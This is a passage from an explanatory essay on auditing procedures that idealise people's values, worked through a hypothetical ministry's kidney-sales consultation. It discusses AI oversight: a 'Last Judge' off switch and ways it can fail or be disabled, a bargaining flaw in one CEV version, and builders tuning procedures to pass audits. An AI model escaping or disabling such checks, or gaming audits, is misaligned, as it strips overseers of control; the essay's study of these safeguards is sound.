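|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Remaining revision | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The factual correction moves opponents by +0.5 and supporters by −0.3, so it contributes only 0.1 overall. The packs differ by 0.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 0.8. With the new pack, the interval for the remaining tilt is −0.27 to 0.47, which passes narrowly.

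These figures show that the results depend on the pack, but not which pack is slanted, since a new pack that left out good evidence could also have reduced the tilt. The case against the old pack rests on its failure to follow its own inclusion rule. The auditor's verdict could read:

With the original briefing pack, the procedure tilted results towards allowing kidney sales by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.27). Both camps had agreed to tolerate a tilt of up to 0.5. The pack omitted six donor studies that met its own inclusion rule. In a second group of 40 people, builders who used a corrected pack produced a tilt 0.6 points smaller (0.4 to 0.8). Their remaining tilt, after factual correction, was 0.1 (−0.27 to 0.47). Builders who favour sales and those who oppose them got nearly the same results. We cannot rule out a bias that all 12 builders share, and we have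 not shown that the results match what these people would think on reflection. The ministry should withdraw the results based on the original pack.

The auditor could have reported only that the results did not depend on the builders' views. That would have been true, but readers would have missed the main problem. Calling the corrected procedure unbiased would be an overstatement.

### Procedures that pass without idealising anyone

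A procedure that returns every subject's starting values unchanged would have done better on these tests than the ministry's. No subject's values change, so the tilt is zero, and builders who follow the procedure must get the same result. It rejects no values, so it cannot debunk selectively. Ruth would pass it on the recognition test, because the result is her own view.

To rule it out, the auditor needs subjects with known errors. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, so bringing it would not help them. In the ministry's case, the interviewer could look for five supporters who wrongly believe the scheme would insure donors for life and say they would oppose it otherwise. The interviewer could also look for five opponents who wrongly believe brokers would recruit the donors and say they would accept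 the scheme if brokers had no part in it. The procedure should revise all ten positions, or give a reason from the transcript for any exception.

A procedure that returns the same answer for everyone also passes the swap. If that answer is 6, the procedure fails the symmetry check, because Ruth moves up by 3 and Daniel down by 1. If the answer is 5, each moves by 2 in opposite directions, and the procedure passes both tests. It may also seem to correct the ten known errors, since it moves every mistaken supporter down and every mistaken opponent up.

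The procedure must also preserve differences that nobody regards as errors. In Arbital's example, people may keep preferring different pizza toppings however much they learn, and it would be unhelpful to give someone green peppers because they are *your* favourite. To test this, the auditor can ask each subject whether they would rather be compensated in money or paid leave. Even a moral realist who expects everyone to agree about kidney sales can accept that well-informed people will answer this question differently. If the procedure gives everyone the same answer, it no longer reflects their individual preferences.

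*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a similar case with real people, who helped build AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, but independent validation gave mixed results. The agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the participants' own. They matched participants best on questions where participants agreed with each other and worst where they differed.

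The study suggests several reasons why participants might have overrated their agents. People tend to prefer things they helped to build, and they often accept a plausible general statement as a description of themselves. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view to match it. An auditor who uses the recognition test should therefore show subjects another person's idealised values as well as their own, without labels. If 70% accept their own version and 65% accept a stranger's, their acceptance is weak evidence that the procedure captured their individual values.

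Random answers can pass the tests too. The movement of the leaves on Yudkowsky's potted plant doesn't depend on the builder's view of kidney sales, so answers read from them would show neither a gap nor a slope over enough subjects. Repeating the procedure on the same transcripts reveals the randomness, because the answers change each time.

A serious proposal can meet all these requirements and still have a grave fault. In one version of CEV, based on Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates bargain on behalf of everyone alive. If they fail to agree, a lottery gives one person complete power. In an example on Arbital, 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If everyone else would use the power well, the lottery's expected value for an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better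 to accept a bargain that gave them nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything. Thomas Cederborg, who pointed out the problem, says nobody had noticed it for over a decade. A swap might not have helped, because builders with opposed moral views would have built in the same fault if they all used this bargaining rule.

### Looking at the answer before accepting it

Someone has to decide whether to inspect the results before anyone acts on them. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who would have programmed a powerful AI to seek glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they build a CEV procedure instead, then inspect its result and are horrified that the future contains no such deaths. If they override it, they lose the benefit of idealising, but if they refuse to look, an unforeseen fault in the procedure might turn their world into paperclips.

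They cannot tell from horror alone which situation they are in. Yudkowsky thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however good it is, because people from earlier centuries would have been shocked by the present. He also accepts a general safety rule against trusting any part of such a system until you see that it works better than you do. That rule is a reason to look, but if he is right about the horror, you also have reason to distrust your reaction to what you see.

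A builder who sees the result can introduce bias even if every repair is correct. Suppose a procedure has four faults that cancel out, two that each raise Ruth's result by 0.5 and two that each lower it by 0.5. A builder who favours kidney sales is disappointed by a result of 4, searches for reasons why it might be too low, and repairs the two faults that lowered it. The result rises to 5, and the satisfied builder stops looking, which leaves it one point too high.

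One way to limit this is to appoint a Last Judge, who can only accept or reject the result. Yudkowsky sums up the principle as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Arbital's version, if the judge rejects the result, the programmers learn only that it was rejected. To guarantee this, the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if they reject the result. A ministry could get most of this protection by asking the approver not to discuss what they saw.

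The limit applies to each run, so it doesn't stop a builder from trying again. If an approver accepts only the one result in eight that suits them, a builder who keeps submitting new versions will need eight tries on average, and the approver's taste will determine the outcome. Arbital adds that after a dozen tries, the version that passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are hidden. The reason is partly statistical. Suppose the approver accepts every sound version but misses the fault in one out of five unsound ones. If half of all versions are sound, 83% of the accepted ones will be. A long run of rejections suggests sound versions are much rarer, and if only one in 20 is sound, the figure falls to 21%.

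The approver can also be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which infants develop separately from their parents, and an approver must weigh the parents' grief against sophisticated moral arguments for letting them go. He doubts he would answer ten such questions correctly.

It might seem better to let an idealised person hold the off switch. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post by Cederborg, objects that the switch would then belong to whatever mind the designers' procedure happened to produce. He describes several ways this could go wrong:

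- The switch might not work, or people who are sure of their design might remove it.
- A careful team that fears a rival might disable it after repeated stops, in the mistaken belief that it is faulty.
- If the judge and the AI's goal both rest on the same mistaken assumption about human minds, the judge may not object to the goal.
- Designers might require that the idealised judge approve of the procedure that created it. This favours minds that approve simply because the procedure produced them.

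Cederborg does not reject the safeguard, but he compares it to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if the driver thinks it protects against everything. The same caution applies to an audit, because an approver idealised by the ministry's own procedure might have inherited the effect of the slanted briefing pack.

Arbital also proposes a vote among the people who contributed to the project, in case most of humanity might, even after reflection, be willing to let others suffer. The machine first works out everyone's combined volition, then that of the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed. The contributors can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. The contributors vote on that result too, and a second rejection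 shuts the machine down safely.

The vote can lead to only three outcomes, so it gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three tries. Arbital defends the second attempt as poetic justice, because people who would act without regard for others have no grounds to complain when someone excludes them. But the contributors still get a veto that nobody else has, and funders and programmers may share the bias that the vote should catch. Excluding the uncaring parts also builds in a moral requirement chosen by the designers, though many people would welcome it.

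A ministry can reduce these problems by giving one supporter and one opponent of kidney sales a veto each, to be used only against gross failures on a list agreed beforehand. The list might include a recommendation to take kidneys by force. Neither person could then reject a result merely because it surprised them.

### Rules for correction

The approver may find a real fault, and so may the auditor. The builder should be able to repair it without steering the result, which requires four rules:

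1. *Change the procedure and not the answer.* Subtracting 0.9 from every result would have removed the ministry's tilt, but it would also have lowered people whom the briefing pack never affected.
2. *Give a reason that does not mention the answer.* The result may prompt the builder to look for a fault, but someone who has never seen the result should be able to recognise the fault. The missing donor studies meet this condition. "Ruth's position looks too high" does not.
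3. *Rerun on fresh subjects.* Suppose a builder tries eight irrelevant changes, and each shifts the tilt in the original 40 subjects by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The most favourable of the eight will reduce the tilt by about 0.3 on average, and this apparent improvement will vanish with new people.
4. *Record every rerun*, including those that made things worse. A reader who sees only the successful repair can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the sixteenth.

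Researchers in several fields of physics follow a stricter version of the second rule, called *blind analysis*. They alter their data so that they don't know the results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). According to a passage Christensen quotes, researchers must make every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the relevant results. Blind analysis takes at least two people, one to hide the data and another to design the analysis, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*.

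In an idealisation, a data manager could toss a coin and reverse the whole scale if it lands heads, so that 8 becomes 2. A builder could then see that Ruth had moved by 3 points, or that repeated runs disagreed, without knowing whether she had moved towards allowing sales. The manager would also have to withhold the written reasons, because they would give away the direction. Withholding them makes some faults harder to find. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, acknowledge a similar difficulty, since the altered data must keep the features that the analysis needs. They also admit that investigators need an incentive to adopt a method that may make desirable results harder to obtain. A ministry can provide that incentive by refusing to pay for unblinded repairs, except where the builder could find the fault only by reading the reasons.

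### Auditors and builders who want a particular result

An auditor can be biased as easily as a builder. In a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, MacCoun and Perlmutter list motives that distort what researchers infer from data, including the wish to support their own theory, to refute competitors, to be first, or to avoid publishing odd results. They note that these motives may be unconscious. An auditor might want to keep the ministry as a client, or to become known for exposing it.

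The auditor in the worked example looked for a shared source only because the symmetry check failed. This was reasonable, but an auditor who favours kidney sales might have looked less hard at a tilt towards sales than at one against them. The auditor can guard against this by writing down the next step for every pattern of results before seeing the data. The data manager can also label the subjects' groups A and B and hide which one opposes sales. Before learning which group is which, the auditor should ask what they would conclude if the tilt were in the opposite direction.

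Checking your own work isn't enough. In the same issue of *Nature* as MacCoun and Perlmutter's article, Silberzahn and Uhlmann recall publishing evidence that noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), could boost careers. A sceptical psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, asked for the data. When they repeated their own analysis, they got the same result. Simonsohn used a different method, which they came to consider better, and found no connection. They now recommend that other teams play devil's advocate. The ministry could apply the builder swap to auditors by giving the same files to two auditors with opposed views on kidney sales, and publishing both verdicts if they differ.

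An auditor who tries several versions of a test is also more likely to get a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one. The auditor should therefore report how many versions they ran.

Builders may tune a procedure to pass the tests. A builder who expects a symmetry check can add a hidden adjustment that moves supporters down until the average revision is zero. One who expects a swap can copy the other builders' method or guess their results. A builder could also work carefully only on the audit's subjects.

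The ministry can make this harder by mixing the audit's transcripts with ordinary cases, so that builders don't know which ones count. The auditor can keep the known errors secret and change them for every audit. The builder should also have to justify each revision from the subject's transcript, and coders who don't know the builder's views can check a random sample. A hidden adjustment is hard to justify from a transcript because it moves people who made no mistake and changed none of their reasons, so the auditor can include several such people. For example, if Daniel already knows the facts and has considered the arguments on both sides, a builder who lowers him from 7 to 6 should be able to say which of Daniel's own beliefs led to the change.
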